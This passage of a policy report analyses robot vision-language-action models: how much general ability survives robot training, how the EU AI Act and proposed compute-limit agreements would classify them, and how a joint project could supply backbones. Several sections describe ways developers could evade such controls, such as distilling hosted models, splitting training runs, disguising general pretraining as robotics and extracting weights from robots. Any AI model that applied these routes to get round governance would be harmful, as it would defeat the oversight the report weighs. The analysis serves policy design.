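The results for nanoAstra are harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues tested it on the 50 tasks of RoboTwin 2.0, in scenes with random changes, without training it on any simulated demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.8% of attempts, compared with 10.8% for the next-best VLA, 8.2% for its own Qwen3.5 backbone and 1.4% for π0.5. That rate is too low for use in a home, but it was the highest in the comparison, and nanoAstra's developers had tried to preserve its general ability. However, its text commands and 5,300 hours of robot data may explain more of its lead than any knowledge it retained.

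Preserving general capability has drawbacks. VLM2VLA typically took 6.1 seconds to generate a set of actions and could not rotate the gripper. Zhou and colleagues found that simply mixing general data into training made their robot worse, so they had to give robot control and general tasks partly separate weights. The resulting model, ChatVLA, succeeded in 55 of 107 attempts at varied household tasks, compared with 20 for OpenVLA.

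A company whose robot sorts the same parts all day can let the backbone lose its general abilities. Developers of home robots have the strongest incentive to preserve them, because their robots must handle unfamiliar objects and loosely worded requests. If a joint project allowed only robot models with low scores on tests of general ability, it would burden these developers most.

### What a score of zero proves

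A very low test score can be misleading because it may be lower than guessing would produce. The POPE test asks yes-or-no questions about whether a particular object appears in a picture, so a model that could see nothing and always said yes would be right about half the time. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, robot training reduced Qwen3-VL's score from 88.87 to 0.04. A score that far below chance shows that the model had stopped giving readable answers, but it may still have recognised the objects. A VLA that gives nonsense answers about a cup can often pick one up on command, so at least some of its recognition survives.

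Scores also depend on how testers handle unreadable answers. Zhou and colleagues report that OpenVLA scored zero on MMMU, while Hancock and colleagues report 26.3. The second figure is close to the guessing rate, so the testing software may have assigned random choices to answers it could not read. Hancock and colleagues also report zero for OpenVLA on the English version of another test, MMBench, but 43.0 on the Chinese version. Robot training is unlikely to have erased the model's English and spared its Chinese, so this gap may also come from how the answers were scored.

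Researchers need to distinguish ability that training has erased from ability that the model no longer expresses. Zhou and colleagues think much of the loss is "spurious forgetting", in which the knowledge is still in the weights but robot training has broken its connection to the model's answers.

ChatVLA supports this to some extent. After its robot training, a further stage that included general image-and-text data brought its MMMU score to within four points of the backbone's. Of the three proportions of general data tested, the smallest gave the highest score. That data came mostly from everyday photographs and lacked specialist material, so it can hardly have taught the model university subjects from scratch. Most of the knowledge must have survived from pretraining. But the robot training had included written reasoning, which probably preserved some of the language ability, so a model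 that had lost that ability completely might be harder to restore.

The recovery was also uneven. ChatVLA's remaining deficits were mainly in art theory, laboratory medicine, pharmacy, literature and psychology. Training may have erased some of this knowledge, or everyday photographs may have been the wrong material for restoring it. Specialist subjects matter more than the average score to a regulator worried about dangerous expertise.

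Kachaev and colleagues froze OpenVLA's image encoder and trained a simple classifier to sort photographs into 100 categories using only the encoder's output. The classifier was right 79.9% of the time, and accuracy fell only to 77.5% after further robot training. The encoder had therefore kept useful visual distinctions, but the team gives no figure for the original backbone, so it is unknown how much was lost in the earlier training. When they used a separate image model to keep OpenVLA's internal values closer to general-purpose ones, its scores on the board tests rose from 69% to 82% for colour and from 40% to 48% for shape, but hardly improved for the other concepts.

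*Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger recovery. On VQAv2, a test of questions about everyday photographs, PaliGemma scored 53.8 and π0.5, which is built on it, scored 8.2. The researchers combined the weights of the two models, and the resulting model scored 48.7 and controlled a simulated robot about as well as π0.5. This shows that one network can have both abilities. But the combined model got its ability to answer the questions at least partly from PaliGemma's original weights, so its score can't show how much of that ability remained in π0.5.

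A low score is therefore poor evidence that a robot model is harmless. A high score is more informative, because a model can't consistently answer hard questions without some relevant ability. But these studies mainly test whether models can answer questions about images, so they provide little evidence of how well a robot model could write software or plan a long project, which matter more for general capability.

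### What a robot model adds to a free download

The risk also depends on what people can get elsewhere. A marginal test asks what a robot model would give someone that the best freely downloadable model would not. Suppose that R is the backbone's score on some relevant test, r is the share of it that the robot model keeps or could recover, and F is the score of the best free model. The robot model offers extra general capability only if

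rR > F

π0.7 is built on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Anyone can download that backbone, so F is at least as high as R, and since r is at most 1, rR cannot exceed F. Hancock and colleagues measured an MMMU score of 39.3 for Gemma 3 at this size. A robot model that kept nine-tenths of that would score about 35. Qwen3-VL, a free model of the same size, scored 51.7 in Xiaomi's tests, so someone looking for general capability would have no reason to start with the robot model.

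The same reasoning applies to TwinBrainVLA, even though it contains a complete VLM, because that VLM, Qwen3-VL, is free to download. It also applies to the robot controller with the 552-billion-parameter DeepSeek backbone, as long as DeepSeek's weights remain available.

An open backbone could fail the test in two ways. A robotics company might give it so much additional general training that R rises above F, in which case the company has developed a new general model. Or a joint project might ban the distribution of old weights, and robots could become one of the easier places to find them. That would still matter very little for a model as weak as Gemma 3.

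The opposite is true of a restricted frontier backbone, because there is no free copy. Suppose it scores 90 on a test of some sensitive ability and the best free model scores 60. The robot version would be worth having if it kept more than two-thirds (60/90) of the backbone's score. The three successful models in the MMMU table kept about nine-tenths of their backbones' scores. At that rate, the robot version would score 81, well above the best free model. Even if robot training reduced the score to zero, the project would still have to consider how much of the ability someone could recover.

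How much general capability the robot model loses matters only if someone has the finished model but not its original backbone, such as a customer who buys the robot or a thief who copies its memory. The licensed developer already has the original weights. Freezing the backbone offers no protection against the customer or the thief, because the robot still contains the complete backbone. Low-rank adaptation is similar if the developer stores the correction separately from the original weights, which then remain intact.

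The gap between R and F would probably grow over time if a joint project stopped new open releases and kept improving its own models, because F would stay roughly constant while R rose. A backbone might therefore offer much more extra capability in the project's fifth year than in its first. But the marginal test measures only what is new to the person who gets the model, and a backbone can be better than every free model and still be too weak to be dangerous. The project would need to judge separately how much capability is too much.

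### Distillation from a licensed model

A joint project could keep the weights on its own servers and let robotics developers use only the outputs. That would stop them from copying the model directly, but they could still distill it by training their own models on those outputs.

In VLM2VLA, Hancock and colleagues used Gemini 2.5, one of Google's hosted models, to label a public set of robot recordings. Gemini divided each recording into steps and described the purpose and direction of each movement. The team then trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on these descriptions and the recorded movements. Some of Gemini's understanding of the recordings passed into a model the team controlled, even though they never had Gemini's weights.

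Training on descriptions of robot movements, such as a gripper moving towards a carrot, improved Gemma 3's control of a robot, but there is no sign that it gave the model Gemini's wider abilities. After this training, Gemma 3 scored lower on nine of the 12 general tests and higher on three. A robotics company that uses a licensed model only to label recordings would probably gain little that the project wanted to restrict.

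Developers may want more than labels, however. For nanoAstra, Guo and colleagues had a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model describe the steps in their recordings, which is again distillation for robotics. To keep the smaller model's general abilities, they also trained it on 1.55 million general examples, including about 72,000 on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Those came from an existing dataset. Under a joint project, a developer might instead have the licensed model write such examples, and training on them could give the developer's own model new general abilities as well as preserve its existing ones.

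Mixed training, which combines robot data with general questions and answers, makes misuse of a hosted model harder to recognize. The model's owner can see every request, and thousands of chemistry questions from a robot maker would normally look suspicious. But mixed training gives a robot maker a legitimate reason to collect general questions and answers, because they help its robot models retain the meanings of words. The owner would have to judge whether the number and difficulty of the questions fitted that purpose.

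## How the EU AI Act and proposed agreements would classify a robot model

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models. Proposed agreements to create a joint project or halt frontier development would have much heavier consequences. The Act and the proposals both rely on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. This makes a VLA hard to classify, because usually one company did most of the training and another turned the result into a robot controller.

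### The EU's definition

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur gives the full definition on its page *General-purpose AI models*. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market, so an experimental VLA in a university laboratory is exempt.

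"Significant generality" is hard to apply to a particular model, so the European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 with a simpler test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes this much compute as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large training dataset. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with an earlier working paper, shows that the Commission first considered a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The guidelines were apparently still current in July 2026, since DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists Commission guidance up to that month and includes no replacement.

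For most models, the classification means that the supplier, or "provider", must document the model, inform companies that build on it, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP may count as presenting systemic risk, in which case its provider must also notify the Commission and reduce the risk. Neither compute threshold prohibits training a model.

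### Movements and the output test

The Commission's test assumes that a general model produces text, pictures or video. Robot models vary in what they produce.

| Model | Output | Meets the output condition? |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | movements | no |
| RT-2 | language-model tokens, which software limits to movements | unclear |
| nanoAstra | movements written as text, and answers to questions | yes |
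| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | text | yes |
| π0.7, VLA | movements | no |
| π0.7, high-level policy | written steps | yes |
| π0.7, world model | images | probably |

RT-2's classification depends on whether a regulator examines the network alone or together with the software that filters its output. The Act's duties apply to each model separately, so a single robot running π0.7 can contain one network that fails the condition and two that may meet it.

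A model below the compute threshold may still qualify as general-purpose, and one above it may not, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The legal definition does not list outputs, and under the EU AI Act's *Recital 97* it should be based on a model's key functional characteristics. A robot that can fold laundry, make espresso and clean a kitchen arguably performs a wide range of distinct tasks. Another recital treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, as nearly all VLA backbones were.

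A VLA like π0 probably falls outside the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. The Commission chose text, images and video because a model that generates them can serve many purposes, whereas joint angles are useful only to a robot. Technology's Legal Edge also reports that the guidelines place weather models outside the definition, and joint angles are more like a weather forecast than like text. This reading will be harder to defend as robots learn more tasks.

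### Estimating a backbone's compute

A standard approximation for training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To process one token, the network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many again, which makes six.

Google's technical report on Gemma 3 gives 4 trillion training tokens for the 4-billion-parameter version, the backbone of π0.7. Its compute was therefore about

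6 × (4 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^22 FLOP

which is 4% below the EU line. The approximation is not that precise. The model has closer to 4.3 billion parameters with its image encoder, and using that figure gives 1.03 × 10^23, just above the line.

Google also trained Gemma 3 by distillation from a larger model, which it does not identify. The Act includes the generation of synthetic data in a model's training compute, so a regulator might also count the compute used to run the larger model. If that model had 27 billion parameters, like the largest Gemma 3, producing outputs for 4 trillion tokens at two operations per parameter per token would have taken another 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The total would be about three times the EU's 10^23 FLOP threshold.

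The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which Unitree used, is easier to classify. Alibaba reports training the underlying language model on 18 trillion tokens of text, followed by further training on about 4.1 trillion tokens that included images. The language model has 7.6 billion parameters, and the complete VLM has 8.3 billion.

| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6 × 7.6 billion × 18 trillion | 8.2 × 10^23 |
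| Images and text | 6 × 8.3 billion × 4.1 trillion | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| Total | | 1.0 × 10^24 |

The figure in the second row is slightly too high because Alibaba trained only the image encoder for part of that stage. Qwen2.5-VL still took about ten times as much compute as Gemma 3, with only twice the parameters. Under the EU test, Qwen2.5-VL is clearly a general-purpose model, though well below the threshold for systemic risk.

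### When a robot maker becomes the provider

Google and Alibaba have the provider's duties for these backbones. Under a rule of thumb in the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies one of them becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the 10^23 FLOP threshold instead. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for what it changed.

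A third of Gemma 3's compute is 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Robot developers rarely publish their own compute, but the amount of data they use gives a rough idea. Suppose a VLA has 5 billion parameters, and its developer takes one training example from each second of recording. If each example contains 1,000 tokens, mostly from camera images, an hour of recordings requires

3,600 × 1,000 × 6 × (5 × 10^9) ≈ 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP

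each time the developer goes through it. OpenVLA's developers went through their data 27 times. The table applies these assumptions to the amounts of data that four companies have reported.

| Data | Hours | One pass (FLOP) | 27 passes (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree's real-robot data | 340 | 3.7 × 10^19 | 9.9 × 10^20 |
| Physical Intelligence's own data for π0 | 10,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 2.9 × 10^22 |
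| Generalist's recordings | 500,000 | 5.4 × 10^22 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| One year's growth of Figure's Index | 18 million | 2.0 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^25 |

The table suggests where the one-third rule starts to matter for a VLA built on Gemma 3, not how much compute the companies actually used. Neither Generalist nor Figure's latest model uses a VLM, and a developer with that much data would probably make fewer passes. A company with 10,000 hours of data would stay just below the threshold even after 27 passes, while one with 500,000 hours would exceed it in a single pass.

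OpenVLA came close to the 33% limit with an academic team's resources. Its robot training took at most 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or up to 29% of the roughly 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP used to train its language model, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens).

The limit is a fraction of the compute used to train the original model, so it is easier to exceed with a weaker backbone. A company that further trained Qwen2.5-VL, the stronger model, could use about ten times as much compute before becoming a provider as one that further trained Gemma 3.

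The rule also applies only if the modified model is still general-purpose. If a factory-robot company trains its backbone until the model loses its language ability and outputs only movements, the company probably has no provider duties, however much compute it uses. The developer of a home robot that can still converse might have them.

When one company makes both the backbone and the robot model, the guidelines treat everything it does to the backbone after the main pretraining run as part of the same model. Google's robot training would add to Gemini's total training compute, while Physical Intelligence compares the compute for its own training with a third of Gemma's. Two similar VLAs could have different legal positions because of who trained the backbone.

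### The limits in the proposals

Under the proposed agreements, a training run that exceeds a compute limit could be illegal. Three of the five proposals appeared in the opening section: the MAGIC consortium, the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Forethought's outline of a US-led project.

The fourth proposal, *A Narrow Path* by the campaign group ControlAI, sets out three phases: prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, build a stable international system of oversight, then develop transformative AI under human control. A separate ControlAI brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, details a licensing scheme for national regulators. The fifth proposal, *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), argues for preventing the development of artificial general intelligence, which it defines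 as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

| Proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | Above that level | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues (MAGIC) | 10^24 | banned outside the consortium | not mentioned |
| ControlAI's brief | 10^25 | licence required | separate licence for applications of a licensed model |
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^22 | approval and monitoring | same rule |
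| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 | banned | banned above 10^23 |
| Forethought | 10^27 | approval required | a related paper discusses it as a loophole |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | banned | included in the total |

Hausenloy and colleagues say in a footnote that their figure is suitable for 2023. Aguirre would also cap the speed of running a model at 10^20 operations per second.

Gemma 3 falls below every ban in the table. A company could train a new backbone of that size without a licence under four of the proposals and with approval under the MIRI draft. Qwen2.5-VL is borderline under the MAGIC and MIRI bans and far below the other limits. Developers outside a joint project on these terms could therefore still lawfully make small backbones. These might be worse than today's, because Gemma 3 was trained using a larger model, and developers outside the project might have only old large models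 to use.

The lower limits may also fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower their limit over time to account for this. At that rate, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years. Under the assumptions above, a single pass through 500,000 hours of robot data would then be illegal, though the robot model would be no more dangerous than before. Scher and colleagues would instead restrict research into better training methods, which might make lowering the limits unnecessary.

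### Counting inherited compute

Whether a robot model exceeds a limit can depend on whether its backbone's compute counts toward that limit. The first row below uses OpenVLA's maximum. The other two rows assume 10,000 hours of data and 27 passes through it, and the last row also adjusts for Qwen2.5-VL's larger size.

| Robot model | Own training (FLOP) | Backbone (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
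| OpenVLA, on Llama 2 | up to 2.4 × 10^22 | 8.4 × 10^22 | up to 1.1 × 10^23 |
| VLA on Gemma 3, 4 billion | 2.9 × 10^22 | 9.6 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| VLA on Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 4.8 × 10^22 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |

Each of the three models is below the EU's 10^23 FLOP threshold if only its own training compute is counted. If the compute inherited from its backbone is included, all three are at or above that threshold, and the third also exceeds the 10^24 FLOP limits in MAGIC and the MIRI draft.

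An appendix to Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* defines training compute to include data preparation, training, fine-tuning and any other computation that contributed to the network. If another AI model generated some of the training data, that model's training compute counts too, and the same rule applies to the data it was trained on. The rule stops applying once a person has significantly changed the generated material.

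This could add far more compute than the backbone does. VLM2VLA's total would include the compute used to train Gemini 2.5, which labelled its robot recordings. Similarly, the total for a robot trained in simulations written by Gemini 4 Argon would include Argon's compute. A controller with a few billion parameters might then exceed the limit because a frontier model had labelled its data. It is unclear how far back the count would go, because people made the original recordings but did not edit Gemini's descriptions.

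The MIRI draft counts any training of a model created before the agreement as post-training, which has its own limit of 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, but think an agreement could prevent large modifications. A robot maker could continue to fine-tune Qwen2.5-VL even though that model's original training took about 10^24 FLOP. For a 5-billion-parameter model, the post-training limit would allow one pass through about 900,000 hours of recordings, or 27 passes through 34,000 hours. Article IV sets these limits for each run and has no rule for adding up successive runs, so a developer might try to divide a large modification into several smaller ones.

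Counting inherited compute helps guard against companies splitting a training run between them, and shows that a small fine-tuning run may have begun with a very capable model. But the total can only grow, even if the model loses general ability. The Xiaomi test model that lost its entire MMMU score had a higher total than the Qwen3-VL backbone it came from. Inherited compute is therefore more useful for deciding which robot models to test than which to ban.

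### Which robots count as specialised

Hausenloy and colleagues give medical imaging and fraud detection as examples of the narrow AI they would leave alone, but do not mention robotics. They would allow models below the limit partly because such models "take supervised actions, not autonomous ones". This reason does not apply to a robot that cleans a kitchen while its owner is out, because nobody is supervising it.

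Article VIII of the MIRI draft permits and encourages research on "robotics for specific tasks", as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. Each version of Helix 2.5 is task-specific because it does a single chore. π0.7 is not, because its developers want one model that can do any job. The condition about cognitive capabilities is a better guide to the danger than the number of tasks, because a robot can learn hundreds of chores without getting better at chemistry or programming.

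That article only concerns research. A robot maker that wanted to exceed the compute limits would need an exemption under Article IV, which could do one of two things:

- allow a supervised training run above 10^24 FLOP
- create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP

The United States and China could each veto an exemption. A robotics company could argue that its products resemble self-driving vehicles, one of the draft's examples.

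ControlAI's brief has no exemption for particular industries. Its application licence covers products that use a licensed model, and approval is automatic if the developer has not significantly upgraded the model's capabilities. A VLA built on a model above 10^25 FLOP would need this licence. Robot training gives the model a major new ability, moving objects, but usually weakens its general abilities. The brief does not specify which of these changes would determine whether approval is automatic. A VLA built on Gemma 3 would not need an application licence, because the backbone is too small to require a licence itself.

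Aguirre's three features (autonomy, generality and intelligence) suit robots better than a division into narrow and general AI. A home robot needs a lot of autonomy and some generality, but not expert knowledge. Aguirre would permit systems with two of the three features, although *Keep the Future Human* warns that they carry more risk and need major efforts to manage. Its appendices also propose strict liability for general autonomous systems, so an injured person would not have to prove negligence. Under this approach, a robot maker could add new chores and greater independence, but would need to avoid adding high intelligence as well.

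### Rules written for other purposes

Some clauses not about robots could affect robotics more than the exemptions do. The MIRI draft would require any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. OpenVLA's developers trained it on 64 A100s, which together are about as fast as 20 H100s, so a similar academic project would have to use a monitored facility.

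The rule would also apply to deployed robots. π0.7 runs its VLA on one H100 and its world model on four. If each robot needed its own five H100s, four robots would use 20, and a company that kept these in one server room would have to declare the room. Running the robots would be legal, since Scher and colleagues intend people to keep using existing AI, but the rule would bring inspectors into an ordinary warehouse.

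The developer of a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to report its code, data and expected compute in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to give written approval. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. If knowledge insulation or flow matching was not on the list, a robot maker would have to wait to use it. A company that records inside customers' homes might also find it difficult to give inspectors access to its data, although the draft includes rules on confidentiality.

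The draft also restricts research on faster or more efficient AI chips. Helix runs on low-power processors inside the robot, and better chips are one way to give such robots stronger models. A freeze in chip design would limit these robots even if the law allowed stronger models.

ControlAI's brief proposes a broad ban on AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems, including models below the compute thresholds. Robot developers routinely use such methods. Figure had a VLM write the instructions for its training clips, Argon builds simulations in which robots practise, and π0.7 was trained on recordings of earlier robot models. ControlAI is concerned about AI that makes itself more powerful, so a regulator could reasonably allow these uses, but the rule would need narrower wording.

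### A robotics company that pretrains its own backbone

If a robotics company could no longer get a satisfactory VLM and decided to pretrain one, it would have a general model at the end of the first stage, just as a chatbot company would. By calling the whole project robotics, the company might obtain a general model that the rules would otherwise prohibit.

Larger training runs would be more visible. The table shows how long runs of various sizes would take on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. It assumes that the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed. The last column shows the time on 100,000 processors of the same speed, the number that Figure's computing deal could eventually cover.

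| Training run | FLOP | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to Gemma 3, 4 billion | 9.6 × 10^22 | about 6 months | under an hour |
| Similar to Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 1.0 × 10^24 | about 5 years | 7 hours |
| EU systemic-risk line | 10^25 | about 50 years | 3 days |
| Forethought's and Aguirre's limits | 10^27 | about 5,000 years | 10 months |

A company could therefore train a backbone like Gemma 3 without attracting attention. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, which a start-up could afford. Training the backbone without approval would violate the MIRI draft, which requires approval above 10^22 FLOP, but the company would gain little over downloading an existing model. It could not secretly train a model near the frontier on such a small cluster.

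Large robotics companies would not need to hide their clusters, because they have a legitimate use for them. Under the earlier assumptions, one training pass through a year's growth of Figure's Index would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, even without any web pages. This is twice the limit in the MIRI draft, so Figure might need an exemption for genuine robotics training. If it had one, an inspector who measured only chips and electricity would have difficulty telling whether the company was training on videos of housework or on scientific papers. ControlAI's brief would require a licence for a data centre above 10^17 operations a second, or about 100 H100s, but the licence would also reveal only that the cluster exists.

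The training data is more revealing. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could see all of it, along with the code, and could obtain copies of the model during and after training. They could compare the compute used with the amount of robot data. A company with 10,000 hours of recordings and a 5-billion-parameter model would have trouble explaining a run of 10^25 FLOP, which is over 300 times what 27 passes over the recordings would take. It might answer that the rest was general data, which supplied 37% of nanoAstra's training tokens. That could plausibly explain a run twice as large as the robot data required, but not a run hundreds of times larger.

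Inspectors should also test the backbone before robot training begins, because the finished VLA might score zero on general questions while the company kept an earlier copy that scored well. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow this test, since the technical body could request intermediate versions and pause the run if it found worrying abilities. The body could also place auditors permanently in organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from restricted research. A robotics company that pretrained its own general models would be an obvious candidate.

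The EU rules are less suited to this case. If the company sold robots that contained the general backbone, Recital 97 would treat the backbone as being on the market, and the usual duties would apply. If it sold only a VLA that outputs movements and kept the original backbone in its laboratory, it would be less clear whether those duties applied. The Act exempts models used only for research and development before they reach the market, and some purely internal uses. Regulators would probably have to argue that the backbone was essential to the product. Even if they succeeded, the company would mainly owe them documentation, and it could keep the model.

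## Ways a joint project could supply robotics developers

A robotics company that could not pretrain its own backbone, because of the project's rules or a lack of money, would have to get one elsewhere. The project could supply backbones in three ways, or it could supply nothing and let companies keep using the weights they already have.

| Arrangement | How it works | Existing example | Main cost to robot makers | What could leak |
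|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted backbone | robots send images to a server and receive movements or plans | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | needs a connection, and the supplier can end access | outputs, which a customer could use for distillation |
| Protected weights on the robot | the robot's computer decrypts the model and runs it | Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, in part | special hardware and less freedom to change the model | the complete weights, if anyone breaks into one robot |
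| Reduced backbone | the project removes dangerous knowledge and hands over the weights | Evo 2, a DNA model trained without many viral genomes | the robot may lack knowledge it needs | whatever fine-tuning can restore |
| Existing weights | companies keep what they have downloaded | Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL | the models age | nothing new |

### A hosted backbone and its latency budget

A robot can use a remote model if it has enough movements in hand to keep going until the next ones arrive. Suppose it makes f movements a second and receives them in chunks of H. It takes a new picture every T seconds, and L is the delay between taking a picture and receiving the movements based on it. Each chunk covers H/f seconds, counted from its picture, and the next chunk arrives T + L seconds after that picture. The robot never runs out of movements if

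T + L ≤ H/f

T + L is also the robot's slowest reaction time, because an event just after one picture has to wait for the next.

π0.7 generates 50 movements at a time and carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new chunk. For a robot that makes 50 movements a second, H/f is one second and T is at most 0.5 seconds. L might then consist of:

- 60 milliseconds for the network, there and back (assumed)
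- 20 milliseconds to compress and decode the images (assumed)
- 127 milliseconds to run the VLA on an H100, the slowest time its developers report

That makes 207 milliseconds, so T + L is 707 milliseconds and the robot has 293 to spare. If the connection stalls for longer than that, the robot has to stop. Running the model on board would save only the first two items, and the third would probably take longer on a robot's own computer than on an H100.

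A delay of 0.7 seconds is fine for folding a shirt. But a cup falls from a 75 cm table in about 0.39 seconds, so it would usually hit the floor before the robot's movements changed. Someone's hand could also move well into the robot's path during the delay, so the sensors that stop the arm must work without the network.

| Job | New output needed | Time available for L | Can it run remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
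| Balance (Helix 02) | 1,000 times a second | 1 millisecond | no |
| Upper-body positions (Helix) | 200 times a second | 5 milliseconds | no |
| Scene understanding (Helix's VLM) | 7 to 9 times a second | 110 to 140 milliseconds | only from a nearby server |
| Chunks of movement (π0.7, at 50 movements a second) | every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds | 500 to 700 milliseconds | yes, on a good connection |
| Planning | every few seconds | seconds | yes |

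Faster servers alone cannot make the first row feasible. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to make a round trip, so the server would have to be within 100 km even if computing took no time.

Model size is less of an obstacle. The controller that Yu and colleagues built on a 552-billion-parameter backbone took 384 milliseconds to produce movements on a real robot. With another 80 milliseconds for the network and images, and assuming the same chunks as π0.7, T + L is 964 milliseconds, just inside the limit. A hosted backbone could therefore be far larger than one that fits inside a robot.

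The running cost looks manageable too. If a chunk takes 38 to 127 milliseconds to compute and each robot needs one every half second, an H100 can serve between 3 and 13 robots. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour, that is roughly $0.30 to $1.30 per robot-hour, excluding any fee the project charges for the model.

The robot maker would also have to train the backbone for its own machines, which it could do on the project's servers. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) compares several methods of removing knowledge from a trained model, and none of them withstood further training on related material. Repeating the removal afterwards takes little compute and recovered part of the effect. The project could do this after each customer's fine-tuning, but only if it keeps the weights.

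A supplier can also retire a hosted model whenever it chooses. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), OpenAI gave customers six months' notice that it would retire GPT-5 about 16 months after its release, and versions that customers had fine-tuned would stop working on the same day. A factory robot may stay in service for ten years or more. If its models were retired on OpenAI's schedule, its maker would have to retrain and retest it several times, so a joint project would need to promise much longer support. Customers might also object that a home robot with a hosted backbone would send pictures of their homes to an international body.

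Hosting keeps the weights out of customers' hands, but they could still distill the model from its outputs.

### Weights stored on the robot

A robot that works in a mine or on a farm may have no dependable connection, so the project might have to put the backbone inside it. Encrypting the file is easy. The difficulty is that a processor needs the real numbers in order to multiply them, so the weights have to be decrypted somewhere inside the machine. A well-protected robot would work roughly like this:

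1. The main chip contains a secret key, set at the factory, that ordinary software cannot read.
2. When the robot starts, code built into the chip checks the digital signature of the first program, which checks the next. This is called secure boot, and it stops anyone from loading altered software.
3. The chip sends the project's server cryptographic proof of which software is running. If the software is approved, the server returns a key for that robot's copy of the weights.
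4. The chip decrypts the weights inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the system that other programs cannot read, and runs the model there.

Robot computers currently support only part of this. NVIDIA's Jetson Orin modules, a common choice for robots, offer secure boot, disk encryption and a trusted execution environment. But that environment runs on the main processor and suits small jobs such as handling keys. The neural network runs outside it, on the graphics processor, so the decrypted weights normally sit in memory that someone with full control of the software could read. NVIDIA introduced protected execution on a graphics processor with the H100, a data-centre chip.

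Even if the protection were complete, attackers would have plenty of time to work on it, because anyone who buys a robot can take it apart at home without facing the guards and monitoring of a data centre. In 2018, security researchers disclosed a flaw in the start-up code of NVIDIA's Tegra X1 chip that let people run their own software on the Nintendo Switch. The code was permanently written into the chip, so Nintendo could not repair the consoles it had already sold. NVIDIA had used the same chip in an earlier Jetson module. In October 2025, another group published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted keys from the trusted execution environments of Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine, and every robot owner has that access to their own robot.

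The number of robots makes this worse, because one successful attack releases the model. If each robot had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of someone extracting its weights, the chance of at least one success among 10,000 robots would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

This assumes that attacks succeed independently. A flaw shared by every chip of one type would be worse, since the first person to find it could publish instructions.

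The project could reduce the risk by requiring each robot to renew its key every few days, which would disable a stolen robot but would not stop anyone from using weights they had already copied. It could also keep the most capable part of the system on a server. Google restricts On-Device 2 to trusted testers, so for now it knows who has the model, but that protection would end if the robots went on general sale.

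A locked model is harder for robot makers to work with, because they could not inspect the weights when a robot behaved strangely and would probably have to send their recordings to an approved site for fine-tuning. Locking a small model may not be worth this trouble, since nobody would steal a model as small as CoRP for its general ability. Theft will matter more as robot computers improve and can hold larger models. NVIDIA's newer Jetson Thor has 128 GB of memory, enough to store around 200 billion parameters at four bits each, though a model of that size would run slowly on it.

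### A backbone with less general ability

The project could instead give developers ordinary weights for a model without the knowledge it considered dangerous. It could filter that material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it, or use unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose knowledge it already has.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested data filtering on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed the 8% to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms linked to biological threats. The resulting model did much worse on questions about potentially dangerous biology, with no measurable loss in its other abilities. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on scientific papers about it. The models resisted this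 training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo safeguards added after pretraining.
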